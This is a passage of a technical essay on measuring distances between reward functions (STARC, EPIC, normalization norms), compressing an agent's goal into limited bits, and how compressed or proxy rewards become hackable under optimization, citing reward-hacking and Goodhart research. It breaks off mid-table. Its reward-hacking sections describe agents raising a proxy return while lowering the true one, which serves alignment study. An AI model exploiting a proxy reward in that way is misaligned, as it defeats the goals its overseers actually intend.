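| x, stay | −0.5 | 0 | −0.525 |
| x, move | 0.5 | 10 | 0.028 |
| y, stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0.525 |
| y, move | −0.5 | −10 | −0.028 |

The column for the policy that always stays is R₂. Its two nonzero entries are the gains from moving once. As shown earlier, these gains are all that matters about a goal in this environment.

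For the distance itself, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, normalize by the L2 norm and take half the L2 distance between the results. This half-L2 distance equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the canonical forms. It is 0 when two reward functions order policies in the same way and 1 when they order them in opposite ways. A reward function that makes all policies equally good is 0.5 from any that doesn't. Canonical forms at right angles are about 0.71 apart. (Skalse and Abate give about 0.5 for this case, but their formula gives 0.71.)

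When two goals differ, the distance between them depends on the canonical form. Suppose a third reward function gives 1 for moving from x to y and 0 otherwise. Its half-L2 distance from R₁ is 0.67 using VAL with a random policy, 0.38 using VAL with the policy that always stays, and 0.68 using the smallest form. All three are STARC distances, so they have the same guarantees.

In the three-outcome example, VAL with a random policy subtracts the average. The true values (1, 0.9, 0) and the compressed values (0.9, 1, 0) are then 10.4 degrees apart, which gives a half-L2 distance of 0.091. For (1, 0, 0), the angle from the true values is 54.8 degrees and the distance is 0.46. EPIC gives the same distances. STARC and EPIC differ when impossible transitions have large rewards. The opposite goals in the two-state environment have an EPIC distance of 0.01 but a STARC distance of 1, the maximum. The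 pair that ranks policies in the same order has an EPIC distance of 0.70 but a STARC distance of 0.

### Why a small distance limits the loss

The proof of soundness starts from the earlier result that an error of at most ε on every transition changes no policy's return by more than ε/(1 − γ). Skalse and colleagues apply this to the canonicalized and normalized rewards instead of the original ones. When there are finitely many states and actions, any two norms are within a constant factor of each other, so a small distance also means a small largest error. For some constant K, every policy π therefore satisfies

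|Jₛ(π) − Ĵₛ(π)| ≤ K · d

where Jₛ and Ĵₛ are the returns under the normalized versions of R and R̂.

Now suppose the agent switches from π₁ to π₂ because the compressed reward scores π₂ at least as high. Then

Jₛ(π₁) ≤ Ĵₛ(π₁) + K · d ≤ Ĵₛ(π₂) + K · d ≤ Jₛ(π₂) + 2K · d

so the switch loses at most 2K · d in normalized units.

Multiplying by n(c(R)), the size of the canonical true reward, restores the original units. Soundness requires a bound in terms of the range of true returns, so n(c(R)) must be at most a constant times this range. This holds because the range is itself a norm on canonical reward functions. It doubles when the rewards double, it obeys the triangle inequality, and it is zero only if the canonical reward is zero everywhere. Since any two norms are within a constant factor of each other, n(c(R)) is at most K' times the range for some K', and the soundness constant U is 2KK'.

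This last part of the proof doesn't work for EPIC, whose canonical form still includes rewards for impossible transitions.

### Why a large distance means that some switch is costly

Completeness is easier to see with occupancy measures. A policy's return is the dot product of its occupancy measure and the reward function. The polytope of achievable occupancy measures lies in a flat space with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, and any part of a reward function perpendicular to that space doesn't affect how policies compare. Skalse and colleagues therefore project both reward functions onto the space and consider the angle θ between the projections. Every STARC distance is within constant factors of this angle.

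The polytope has some thickness in every direction of the space, so a ball of some diameter b fits inside it. If θ is at most 90 degrees, choose two policies at opposite ends of the ball so that the line between them is perpendicular to the projection of R̂ and lies in the same plane as both projections. The compressed reward scores these policies equally, so switching from either one to the other is acceptable. Under the true reward, however, their returns differ by

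b · ‖R‖ · sin θ

where ‖R‖ is the length of the true reward's projection. Switching from the better policy to the worse one loses this amount. If θ is more than 90 degrees, the agent can move directly against the true reward without lowering its compressed score, and it loses b · ‖R‖.

The same geometry gives an upper limit. If the polytope is at most D across and θ is at most 90 degrees, no acceptable switch can lose more than D · ‖R‖ · sin θ.

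For a choice among three outcomes, the polytope is a triangle with one outcome at each corner. Its sides are about 1.41 long, and the largest circle inside it is about 0.82 across. The projection subtracts the average from the true values (1, 0.9, 0), which leaves a length of about 0.78. The limits are then close to the worst losses calculated earlier:

| Compressed values | Angle | Lower limit | Worst loss | Upper limit |
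|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1, 0) | 10.4° | 0.115 | 0.19 | 0.199 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 54.8° | 0.52 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

### Equivalent distances can disagree

Suppose d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete, and W is the worst normalized regret over all acceptable switches. Completeness of d₁ gives L₁ · d₁ ≤ W, and soundness of d₂ gives W ≤ U₂ · d₂. Therefore

d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁) · d₂

and the same argument with d₁ and d₂ exchanged gives a limit in the other direction. Any two sound and complete distances for the same environment thus agree up to constant factors, which mathematicians call bilipschitz equivalence. Skalse and colleagues conclude that STARC is "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the distance between reward functions.

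The result guarantees that all such distances approach zero together, but they may still differ greatly in size because the factors can be large. *STARC* proves that the constants exist without working out how they grow. One can derive their growth for particular cases, starting with the earlier example in which R̂ ranks 100 outcomes correctly except that it scores the worst one highest.

Suppose there are n outcomes with true values 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1, and R̂ gives the same values except that it assigns n to the worst outcome. After subtracting the averages, the correlation between the two is 1 − 6/(n + 1), so the half-L2 distance is

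√((1 − ρ)/2) = √(3/(n + 1))

For 100 outcomes this is about 0.17, and for large n it shrinks as √(3/n), reaching 0.0017 for a million outcomes. The agent always picks the worst outcome, so its normalized regret is 1. The soundness constant U for this distance must therefore be at least 5.8 for 100 outcomes and 577 for a million.

If the L∞ norm (the largest absolute value in a list) replaces the L2 norm in both normalization and measurement, the worst outcome has a normalized value of −1 under R and 1 under R̂. Half the difference is 1, the maximum distance, however many outcomes there are. With a million outcomes, the L2 distance between these goals is 0.0017 and the L∞ distance is 1, although the two distances are theoretically equivalent. An agent that accepts any compressed goal within 0.01 of the true one would accept this goal using the L2 distance but reject it using the L∞ distance.

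The L2 version can also give a large distance for a nearly harmless compression. Suppose one outcome is worth 1 and 10,000 others are worth 0, and R̂ is 0.01 too high for half of the worthless outcomes and 0.01 too low for the other half. No acceptable switch loses more than about 0.02. But the 10,000 small errors together have an L2 norm of 1, about the same as that of the canonical true reward, so the half-L2 distance is 0.38. This is more than twice the distance in the 100-outcome example, where the agent loses everything.

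For a single choice, the L∞ version avoids both problems. If the half-L∞ distance is d, the two rewards' normalized values for any outcome differ by at most 2d, so no acceptable switch can lose more than 4d. Since the normalized returns span at least 1, the normalized regret is also at most 4d. Comparing each outcome with mixtures of the outcomes that R̂ scores highest and lowest shows that the worst normalized regret is at least d/8. Neither constant depends on the number of outcomes.

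This advantage disappears when the agent passes through many states. Suppose chance puts the agent in one of 100 states, where it chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. R̂ is correct in 99 of the states and reversed in the other. An agent that maximizes R̂ loses only 0.01 of the range on average, and the worst acceptable switch loses 0.02. However, the half-L∞ distance is 1, as if the whole goal were reversed. The L1 norm, which adds up absolute values, is more accurate here, though it does badly on the single choices. All the distances below use VAL with a random policy and take half the final distance:

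| Example | Worst normalized regret | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 outcomes, worst one scored highest | 1 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 1 |
| One valuable outcome, 10,000 small errors | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| 100 states, goal reversed in one of them | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |

This is because errors combine differently across actions than across states, and none of these norms suits both. Within a state, the agent can choose the action that R̂ overrates most, so a single large error can determine what it does. But its return is an average over the states it reaches, so an error in one rarely visited state has little effect.

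Skalse and colleagues allow reward functions to be normalized by their range of returns. With this norm and an L∞ distance (not halved), the normalized regret is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the distance, and this soundness constant doesn't grow with the number of states. But calculating the range requires first finding the best and worst policies. Also, with γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 times the distance, so it is uninformative unless the distance is below 0.005.

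### Experiments in random environments

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances, most of them outside the STARC family, in randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. They drew pairs of random reward functions, moved from one to the other in 16 equal steps, and compared the starting function with the result of each step, which gave 49,152 pairs. Without the intermediate functions, almost all the pairs would have been unrelated and the distances would have varied little.

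For each pair, they found the best policy for each reward function and calculated its normalized regret under the other. The table gives the correlation between distance and the average of these two regrets for five ways of canonicalizing. The first three columns of numbers use the same norm for normalizing and measuring, and the last gives the best result from any combination of norms. "VAL, shaping only" is a version of VAL that leaves S'-redistribution in place.

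| Canonicalization | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.597 | 0.618 | 0.555 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.814 | 0.778 | 0.554 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.824 | 0.782 | 0.552 | 0.861 |
| VAL, shaping only | 0.800 | 0.782 | 0.557 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.873 |

The published versions of EPIC and DARD use the L2 norm. With that norm, VAL raises the correlation from about 0.78 to 0.856, and with the L1 norm it reaches 0.873. VAL also did better than EPIC's canonicalization in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms tested. The unexplained share of the variation in regret falls from 39% for EPIC to 24% for VAL with the L1 norm, though Nyanhongo and colleagues call the improvement marginal.

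The choice of norms mattered about as much as the canonicalization. VAL with the L∞ norm had a correlation of 0.756, lower than that of the published version of EPIC, and DARD with the right norms had a slightly higher correlation than VAL with the L2 norm. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance outside the STARC family. It canonicalized rewards with the shaping-only version of VAL, normalized them with an L1 norm, and measured the distance between them with an L1 norm weighted by the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the weighting may have much the same effect as removing S'-redistribution, since it gives impossible transitions no weight.

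The success of the L1 norm is consistent with the example with 100 states. In the random environments, the agent could start in any state, and the differences between reward functions were spread over many transitions. Random pairs of this kind rarely contain one large error in an otherwise accurate reward function, the case in which L1 and L2 distances do worst. The experiment also measured regret only between best policies, whereas soundness and completeness concern the worst acceptable switch. The correlations are therefore evidence about typical errors but provide little evidence about the size of U. Skalse and colleagues left out the smallest canonical forms because they would have taken too much computation.

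### Estimating the distance for a robot arm

In a larger environment, one has to estimate V^π. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, the simulated robot arm, where states and actions are continuous. For each reward function, they trained a neural network to predict the value of a policy that acts at random. They then used sampled transitions to estimate each reward function's L2 distance from the true reward. This distance could range from 0 to 2 because they didn't halve it.

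| Reward function | Correct distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a less important second target | Unknown | 1.26 |
| Random | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the expected order, but their values are far off. A reward function with exactly the same goal as the true reward has an estimated distance of 0.90, almost half the maximum. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute values. That doesn't explain why the estimate for the negative reward is too low. More likely, each network makes its own errors, so any two canonical forms look less related than they are. This would pull every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated reward functions.

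Skalse and colleagues point out that the estimates are still good enough for ranking reward functions. An agent could use such a ranking to choose among compressed goals of the same length, but it couldn't tell from the estimates whether even the best goal was close enough to the true one to be worth adopting.

### The cost of value functions

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends reward distances for offline evaluation when the true rewards are available, because they don't require training a policy. An agent that compresses its own goal has the true rewards, at least until it discards the original goal. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC loses much of the benefit of not training a policy. VAL needs value functions, and calculating them iteratively can take about as much computation as finding a good policy.

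The objection is fair for large environments, although VAL only has to evaluate a fixed policy, not improve it. With a few thousand states, finding V^π for each reward function means solving a system of linear equations, one per state. The Reacher results suggest that accuracy is a bigger obstacle than computing time.

### Errors in the transition probabilities

VAL requires samples of transitions but not an explicit model of the environment. Skalse and colleagues note that the values can even come from a different environment, perhaps one designed to make them easy to calculate. Using another environment's values works for potential shaping but not for S'-redistribution, which depends on the transition probabilities. In the earlier raffle, a reward of 1 per ticket expresses the same goal as −593 for winning and 7 for losing only when 1% of tickets win.

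Suppose the agent calculates V^π for a raffle in which 2% of tickets win, using a policy that buys a ticket half the time. The average reward per step is 0.5 under one function and −2.5 under the other. In the real raffle, VAL then turns the rewards for buying and not buying into (0.5, −0.5) and (3.5, 2.5). The half-L2 distance between these is about 0.65, although it should be zero. The agent can avoid this error by replacing each reward with its expected value in the real raffle before calculating V^π anywhere else.

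Errors in the transition probabilities themselves are harder to avoid. Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny error can matter, because some pairs of reward functions have a distance of zero under one set of probabilities and a large distance under a nearly identical set. They suggest that restricting the set of possible reward functions might exclude such pairs. In the raffle, the problem comes from large rewards that almost cancel, so limiting how much an action's reward can vary with the next state would help. An agent that designs its own compressed reward can impose this limit on R̂ but not on R.

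### Infinitely many states or actions

The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, because all norms are within constant factors of each other only in that case. Skalse and colleagues show how to estimate the distances in continuous environments and leave the theory for future work. The example with n outcomes indicates that the L2 guarantee can't hold unchanged in those environments. The soundness constant has to be at least √((n + 1)/3), which grows without limit, so no single constant works for every n. With a continuous range of actions, R̂ could be exact everywhere except in a tiny region that contains the worst action. Shrinking the region would bring the L2 distance arbitrarily close to zero, but an agent that maximized R̂ would still choose the worst action.

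## How many bits a goal needs at a given level of loss

A STARC distance bounds how much an agent can lose by acting on a particular compressed goal. An agent with limited storage also needs to know how small that distance can be for a given number of bits. This depends on which goals are possible. If only one goal were possible, the stored description could be empty, because the reader would already know the goal.

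### Average loss and worst-case loss

Suppose the true reward R comes from a probability distribution over goals, and the agent stores R̂ in its place. The rate-distortion function is the smallest number of bits that keeps the expected distortion at or below D. Its usual symbol is R(D), but R already stands for the true reward, so call it B(D). In the definition used by *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), a paper on agents that choose what to learn about their environment, it is

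B(D) = min I(R; R̂) subject to E[d(R, R̂)] ≤ D

where d is the distortion measure. The mutual information I(R; R̂) is the average number of bits that R̂ carries about R. An agent with a fixed amount of storage needs the inverse, the distortion-rate function:

D(B) = min E[d(R, R̂)] subject to I(R; R̂) ≤ B

Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) note in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* that the rate-distortion function is convex and never rises as the allowed loss D increases. Each further cut in the loss therefore takes at least as many additional bits as the previous cut of the same size.

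For example, suppose there are two equally likely goals, each the reverse of the other, and the distortion is 1 if the agent stores the wrong one and 0 otherwise. A standard result gives

B(D) = 1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

for D up to 0.5. Storing the right goal every time takes 1 bit, and storing it 90% of the time takes only 0.53 bits. Half a bit isn't an option for a single goal, however. The figure is an average that applies when somebody encodes a long series of goals together. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) applies the same idea to a series of decisions. An encoder observes a changing environment and sends bits to a decision-maker, who can keep average regret below D once the bit rate exceeds the rate-distortion function at D.

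Worst-case loss doesn't require probabilities. The agent uses a codebook, which is a list of N goals, and stores the index of the entry closest to its true goal. This takes log₂ N bits, rounded up, and the worst-case loss is the largest distance from any possible goal to its closest entry.

Expected loss and worst-case loss can differ widely. If one goal has a probability of 99% and its reverse has 1%, an agent that stores nothing and always assumes the likelier goal has an expected loss of only 0.01 but a worst-case loss of 1. The worst case seems the safer standard for an agent that compresses its goal once and then acts on it for years, because it has no later goals to make up for a bad result. However, this standard requires as many bits for far-fetched goals as for plausible ones.

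### Which distortion to use

Rate-distortion theory only requires the distortion to be non-negative, so regret itself can serve. The main candidates are the squared error in the values, the worst normalized regret over all acceptable switches, and a sound and complete distance such as half-L2 STARC:

| Property | Squared error | Worst normalized regret | Half-L2 STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for equivalent goals | No | Yes | Yes |
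| Symmetric | Yes | No | Yes |
| Triangle inequality | Only for its square root | No | Yes |
| Relation to normalized regret | No fixed relation | Exact | Within constant factors |
| Needs transition probabilities | No | Yes | Yes, or samples |

Three goals for a choice among four outcomes show where regret fails as a distance. Let G₁ be (1, 0, 1, 0), G₂ be (0.75, 0.25, 1, 0) and G₃ be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0).

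| True goal | Compressed goal | Worst normalized regret | Half-L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | G₂ | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| G₂ | G₃ | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| G₁ | G₃ | 1 | 0.38 |
| G₃ | G₁ | 0.5 | 0.38 |

G₃ gives the first two outcomes the same value, so an agent that stores it in place of G₁ may switch from the first to the second and lose the whole range. If G₃ is the true goal and the agent stores G₁, the worst switch loses only half the range, for instance from the third outcome to the first. This asymmetry is reasonable for a single compression, since only one of the goals is the true one.

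Worst regret also violates the triangle inequality, which matters more. If an agent compresses G₁ to G₂ and later compresses G₂ to G₃, the worst regrets of the two stages are 0.33 and 0.5. These add up to 0.83, but the worst regret from G₁ to G₃ is 1. The half-L2 distances of the two stages add up to 0.39, just above the distance of 0.38 from G₁ to G₃.

Regret is also awkward to minimize. In a small environment, a linear program over occupancy measures finds the worst acceptable switch exactly, so an agent that only has to judge one compressed goal may not need a distance. But to choose the best of a million compressed goals this way, the agent would have to solve a million linear programs. With a STARC distance, it can canonicalize the true goal once and look for the nearest entry in a codebook of canonical goals.

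For average loss, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm calculates the rate-distortion function by repeatedly improving a code. *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this feasible when the set of possible outputs is discrete. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, call the continuous case an open challenge. Reward functions form a continuous set, but an agent could run the algorithm on a finite codebook fixed in advance.

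### Three outcomes on a circle

The bit counts below are derived from the geometry of STARC distances and are not published results. For a goal over three outcomes, subtracting the average value from each outcome's value gives a point in a plane, and dividing by that point's distance from the origin puts it on a circle. Two goals share a point on the circle exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. The only goal without a point is the one that values all three outcomes equally, so it needs its own codebook entry.

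B bits can label 2^B evenly spaced directions, and every goal is then within 180/2^B degrees of one of them. To turn this angle into regret, recall that no acceptable switch loses more than the width of the triangle of policies, times the length of the true reward after subtracting the average, times the sine of the angle. The triangle is 1.414 wide, and the length is at most 0.816 times the range of values. The worst normalized regret is therefore at most

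1.155 · sin(angle)

for angles up to 90 degrees. The last two columns below give the stored version of the earlier goal (1, 0.9, 0), rescaled to run from 0 to 1, if one of the directions is that of (1, 0, 0).

| Bits | Largest angle | Limit on regret, any goal | Stored version of (1, 0.9, 0) | Its worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.5° | 0.44 | (1, 0.73, 0) | 0.17 |
| 4 | 11.25° | 0.23 | (1, 0.73, 0) | 0.17 |
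| 5 | 5.6° | 0.11 | (1, 0.93, 0) | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.7° | 0.014 | (1, 0.90, 0) | 0.001 |

The fourth bit halves the largest angle but does nothing for this goal, because none of the eight new directions is closer to it.

All the stored versions keep the outcomes in the right order, so the worst normalized regret equals the error in the middle value. With three bits, the agent would trade the second outcome for a 73% chance of the first and a 27% chance of the third. The true value of this gamble is 0.73, compared with 0.9 for the second outcome.

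This suggests a simpler code, in which the agent stores the order of the three outcomes and a value of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 for the middle one. The six possible orders and five values give 30 goals, which fit in five bits and limit the regret to 0.1, slightly better than 32 evenly spaced directions. Two of the 32 labels are left over, and one can stand for indifference.

Rounding the raw values can produce much more regret than using a codebook of directions, even with many more bits. Suppose a goal gives each of three outcomes a value between 0 and 1, and the agent stores each value in 8 bits, for 24 bits in all. The values it can store are about 0.004 apart, so the goal (0.001, 0.0009, 0) rounds to (0, 0, 0). The squared error is less than two millionths, but the agent no longer has any reason to avoid the worst outcome, and its normalized regret can be 1. The codebook with 32 directions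 stores the same goal in 5 bits with a regret of 0.03.

Erasing small values makes sense when they are part of a larger goal. If the agent also makes decisions worth 1 each, losing 0.001 on this one hardly matters. But when the three values are the entire goal, there is nothing larger to compare them with.

### Larger environments

As shown earlier, |S|(|A| − 1) numbers determine how a goal ranks policies in a fixed environment. Call this number k. Ignoring scale, the goals form a sphere in k dimensions, and a codebook has to cover its surface with patches, one for each entry. If the permitted distance is ε, each patch has an area roughly proportional to ε^(k−1), because a point on the surface can move in k − 1 independent directions. The worst-case number of bits is therefore about

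(k − 1) · log₂(C/ε)

for some constant C. With 10 states and 4 actions, k is 30, so halving the permitted distance costs about 29 bits.

The total number of bits is harder to determine than its growth. Keeping the half-L2 distance within 0.1 in this environment takes at least 69 bits, because each codebook entry covers only a small patch of the sphere, and fewer bits would give too few patches to cover it all. For an upper limit, a standard packing argument, which Arumugam and Van Roy use to count bits for models of an environment, shows that (1 + 2/η)^k points are enough to come within an L2 distance of η of every point on the sphere. A half-L2 distance of 0.1 corresponds to η = 0.2, which gives 11³⁰ points, or 104 bits. Storing all 400 rewards at the usual 32 bits each would take 12,800 bits.

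Large goals still need many bits after these savings. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, k is 90,000, and each halving of the distance takes about 90,000 more bits, or 11 kilobytes. By comparison, the full list of a billion rewards would take 4 gigabytes.

The number of bits needed to limit regret depends on the constants U and L in the definitions of soundness and completeness. Keeping the distance below w/U guarantees a normalized regret of at most w. By completeness, every codebook with that guarantee must keep the distance below w/L. The numbers of bits needed to meet these two limits differ by about (k − 1) · log₂(U/L). If U is a thousand times L, the difference is about 289 bits in the small environment, several times what the codebook itself needs. Changing the norm can therefore change the estimated storage a great deal, but each halving of the permitted regret still adds about 29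 bits.

### Structure in the likely goals

Covering every direction on the sphere allows for goals that no one would have, such as one with an independent random value for each state and action. Restricting the goals to a simpler family reduces the number of dimensions. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) counts codebook entries for two such families.

In the simplest family, the reward is a weighted sum of d features of the situation and action, and the vector of weights has a maximum length. A list of at most (1 + 2/η)^d vectors is enough to approximate every allowed vector to within η times that maximum. With five features and η = 0.1, identifying an entry in the list takes 22 bits, however many states there are. The paper also shows that changing the weights changes any action's shortfall from the best available action by at most a constant times the size of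 the change. An agent that picks the best action under the stored weights therefore loses at most a tenth of the largest shortfall that any allowed weights could produce. As with rounding, a goal with very small weights can still disappear.

The other family consists of rewards that depend on an m × n table of weights with low rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns generate the whole table. If r patterns are enough, the number of entries is at most (9/η)^((m+n+1)r). For a 100 × 100 table with two patterns and η = 0.1, this bound is about 2,600 bits. Treating the 10,000 weights as unrelated would raise it to about 44,000 bits.

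Descriptions can also be shorter on average when some goals are more likely than others. Suppose an agent in the environment with 10 states has a 50% chance of having one particular goal and could otherwise have any goal. One bit can record whether it has the likely goal, and if it doesn't, 104 more bits can describe its goal. The average length falls from 104 bits to 53, but the longest description grows to 105.

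### Compressing the environment instead of the goal

Most research on agents with limited capacity compresses something other than the goal. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) applies rate-distortion theory to an organism's perceptions and uses lost reward as the distortion. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) compresses the best decision by replacing it with an action that carries as little information about it as possible while keeping the expected loss of reward to at most D.

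Arumugam and Van Roy extend this approach to agents that learn about an environment over many episodes. The agent starts out uncertain about the rewards and transition probabilities, which together make up its model. Learning the exact model may take more bits than the agent can acquire or retain, so it aims for a simpler model, called a learning target. In each episode, it calculates the compression that carries the fewest bits about the true model while keeping the expected distortion within D. It then draws a possible model from its current beliefs, compresses it, follows the best policy for the compressed model and updates its beliefs.

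One of Arumugam and Van Roy's distortion measures comes from value equivalence, a condition introduced by Grimm and colleagues. Given a set of policies and a set of functions that assign values to states, two models are value equivalent if the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state is the same in both models for every policy, function and current state. The distortion is the largest squared difference between the two models' sums. If the sets include all policies and all functions, no other model is equivalent to the true one. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that shrinking the sets never increases the number of bits required.

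Their other distortion measure is the largest squared difference in Q*, the expected future reward from taking a given action and acting optimally afterwards. For K episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the agent's expected total regret is at most

√(Γ · K · B(D)) + 2K(H + 1)√D

The first term is the regret from learning the compressed model. It depends on Γ, an upper limit on the squared regret per unit of information gained. Arumugam and Van Roy assume that such a limit exists and leave the proof to future work. The second term is the regret from aiming for a compressed model at all. For H = 10 and D = 0.0001, it comes to 0.22 per episode, out of a largest possible return of 10. As the number of episodes grows, the first term shrinks per episode, but the second stays the same. If the agent can acquire only B bits, the bound has B in place of B(D) and D(B) in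 place of D.

They illustrate the trade-off with an environment made of many smaller ones running at once, where rewards in the nth are at most 1/n. An agent with little capacity should learn the first few and ignore the rest. The same reasoning applies to a goal with many parts of decreasing importance, and is consistent with Bostrom's suggestion that an agent might discard a part that is unlikely to matter.

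Compressing a goal can also reduce the reward an agent earns, even if the agent knows its environment and its true reward and so has nothing left to learn. If Q* under the compressed reward R̂ is within ε of Q* under the true reward for every state, action and step, the best action under R̂ loses at most 2ε at each step, or 2Hε over an episode of H steps.

Their distortion measures aren't suited to identifying equivalent goals, though. In the two-state environment, R₁ and R₂ express the same goal and differ only by shaping, but the optimal value of staying in y is 10 under R₁ and 0 under R₂, a squared difference of 100. Doubling every reward also changes Q*. A code based on this distortion would use bits to encode scale and shaping. The bound also covers only the policies the agent follows in their algorithm, not every switch that looks acceptable under the compressed goal.

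Most of the bits in a model describe transitions. If the agent divides rewards and probabilities into bins of width 0.1, Arumugam and Van Roy's counting argument gives at most 214 bits for the rewards in an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, and at most 2,143 for the transition probabilities. Although these are upper limits, they suggest that an agent short of storage would usually save more bits by simplifying its transition probabilities than by simplifying its goal.

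An agent that knows its environment could also store only the best policy instead of the goal. With 4 actions, this takes 2 bits per state, or 20 bits for 10 states, compared with at least 69 bits to store the goal to within a distance of 0.1. The policy loses nothing while every action remains available. But if the best action in some state becomes impossible, the policy contains no information about which other action to choose. An agent that stored the goal can still use it to choose, and the limit on regret still applies because it already covered the policies that remain available.

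Arumugam and colleagues simulated an agent's decisions under increasing penalties on information. The agent chose among three actions with estimated rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and was equally uncertain about each. When the penalty was low, it sometimes tried the actions that looked worse, in proportion to their chance of being best. At moderate penalties it settled on the action with the highest estimate, and at very high penalties it chose almost at random. Limiting information can therefore simplify an agent's behaviour without making it worse in the short run, up to a point.

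A brief search found no published work that compresses reward functions to a limited number of bits while treating equivalent goals as the same. In the work of Marklund and colleagues, a designer can use only a k-bit message to convey a goal. A designer who knew the agent's environment could choose that message using a codebook of canonical goals.

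## Approximate goals under full and limited optimization

A small STARC distance limits how much an agent can lose by switching to a policy that looks acceptable under the compressed reward. A stricter requirement is that no switch that is an improvement under the compressed reward is worse under the original. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call R and R̂ hackable if some pair of policies satisfies Ĵ(π₂) > Ĵ(π₁) but J(π₂) < J(π₁), and unhackable if no pair does.

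### Why nearly every compressed goal is hackable

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, omitting the kitchen from the compressed reward never reverses the order of two policies. If the compressed reward also omits the bedroom, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the true return is 1 for the attic and 2 for the other two. As a rule of thumb, omissions are safe when everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing that remains.

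Even the first omission is hackable if policies can choose at random. Cleaning the attic half the time has a proxy return and a true return of 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives all policies the same return.

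The reason is that return is linear in the occupancy measure. For any point in the polytope, the policies with the same true return form a flat slice through that point, and the policies with the same compressed return form another. If the two slices cross, there is a wedge between them where the true return is higher than at the point and the compressed return is lower. When the point is inside the polytope, an agent can achieve some of the policies in the wedge, however narrow it is, so R and R̂ are hackable. If the slices coincide instead, R and R̂ rank policies either in the same order or in opposite orders, and they are hackable if the orders are opposite.

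Excluding bad policies doesn't help. The compressed goal can still diverge from the original among policies within a fixed margin of the best compressed return, and among policies that are almost deterministic.

However, the loss can be tiny. The eight-bit version of the goal (1, 0.9, 0) from earlier is hackable, but no acceptable switch loses more than about 0.1% of the range. A finite codebook can match only finitely many goals exactly, so almost every goal becomes hackable when an agent compresses it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and suggest ignoring disagreements that lose less than some ε. If a sound distance between the goal and its compressed version is small enough, every disagreement is guaranteed to lose less than ε.

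### Finite sets of policies

If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, such as the deterministic ones, the wedge may contain none of them. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in this case, every true reward has an unhackable compressed version that drops some distinctions without making all policies equal. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite, avoiding reward functions that make all policies equal. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so the first reward function that produces a tie has lost a distinction without reversing any, and is therefore unhackable.

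*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition the theorem needs, that the occupancy measures don't all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, any reward function that doesn't tie them ranks them either as the true reward does or in the opposite order.

An agent can't always drop one distinction and keep the rest, though. Skalse and colleagues examine an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. For one order of the four policies, a compressed reward can tie the worst two and keep the rest in order, with returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5. But any reward function that ties the middle two reverses the order of another pair, unless it ties all four.

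An unhackable compression can still lose reward, because the definition of unhackability ignores ties. If an agent picks one of three outcomes without randomizing, (1, 0, 0) is unhackable with respect to (1, 0.9, 0). But (1, 0, 0) ties the last two outcomes, so an agent that uses it can lose 0.9 when the first outcome is unavailable.

Simplifying the transition probabilities instead of the goal carries a similar risk. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, over all stochastic policies, any two transition models have some pair of policies where the first is better under one model and worse under the other, unless both models give the same ranking of policies or one of them makes all policies equal. For finite sets of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward function do not guarantee a safe simplified model.

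### More optimization can lower the true return

The discussion so far has covered whether a harmful switch exists, but not whether an agent would make it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies the policies that an agent passes through as it improves its compressed return. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being reliable once people try to maximize it.

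The paper models the agent as moving through the polytope in whichever direction raises the compressed return fastest. Inside the polytope, it moves parallel to the projection of R̂. If the angle between the projections of R and R̂ is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too. When the agent reaches a boundary, it has to turn and move along it, and the true return may start to fall.

Take the true values (1, 0.9, 0) and the compressed values (0.9, 1, 0), and let the agent start by choosing among the three outcomes at random:

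| Stage | Probability of each outcome | Compressed return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
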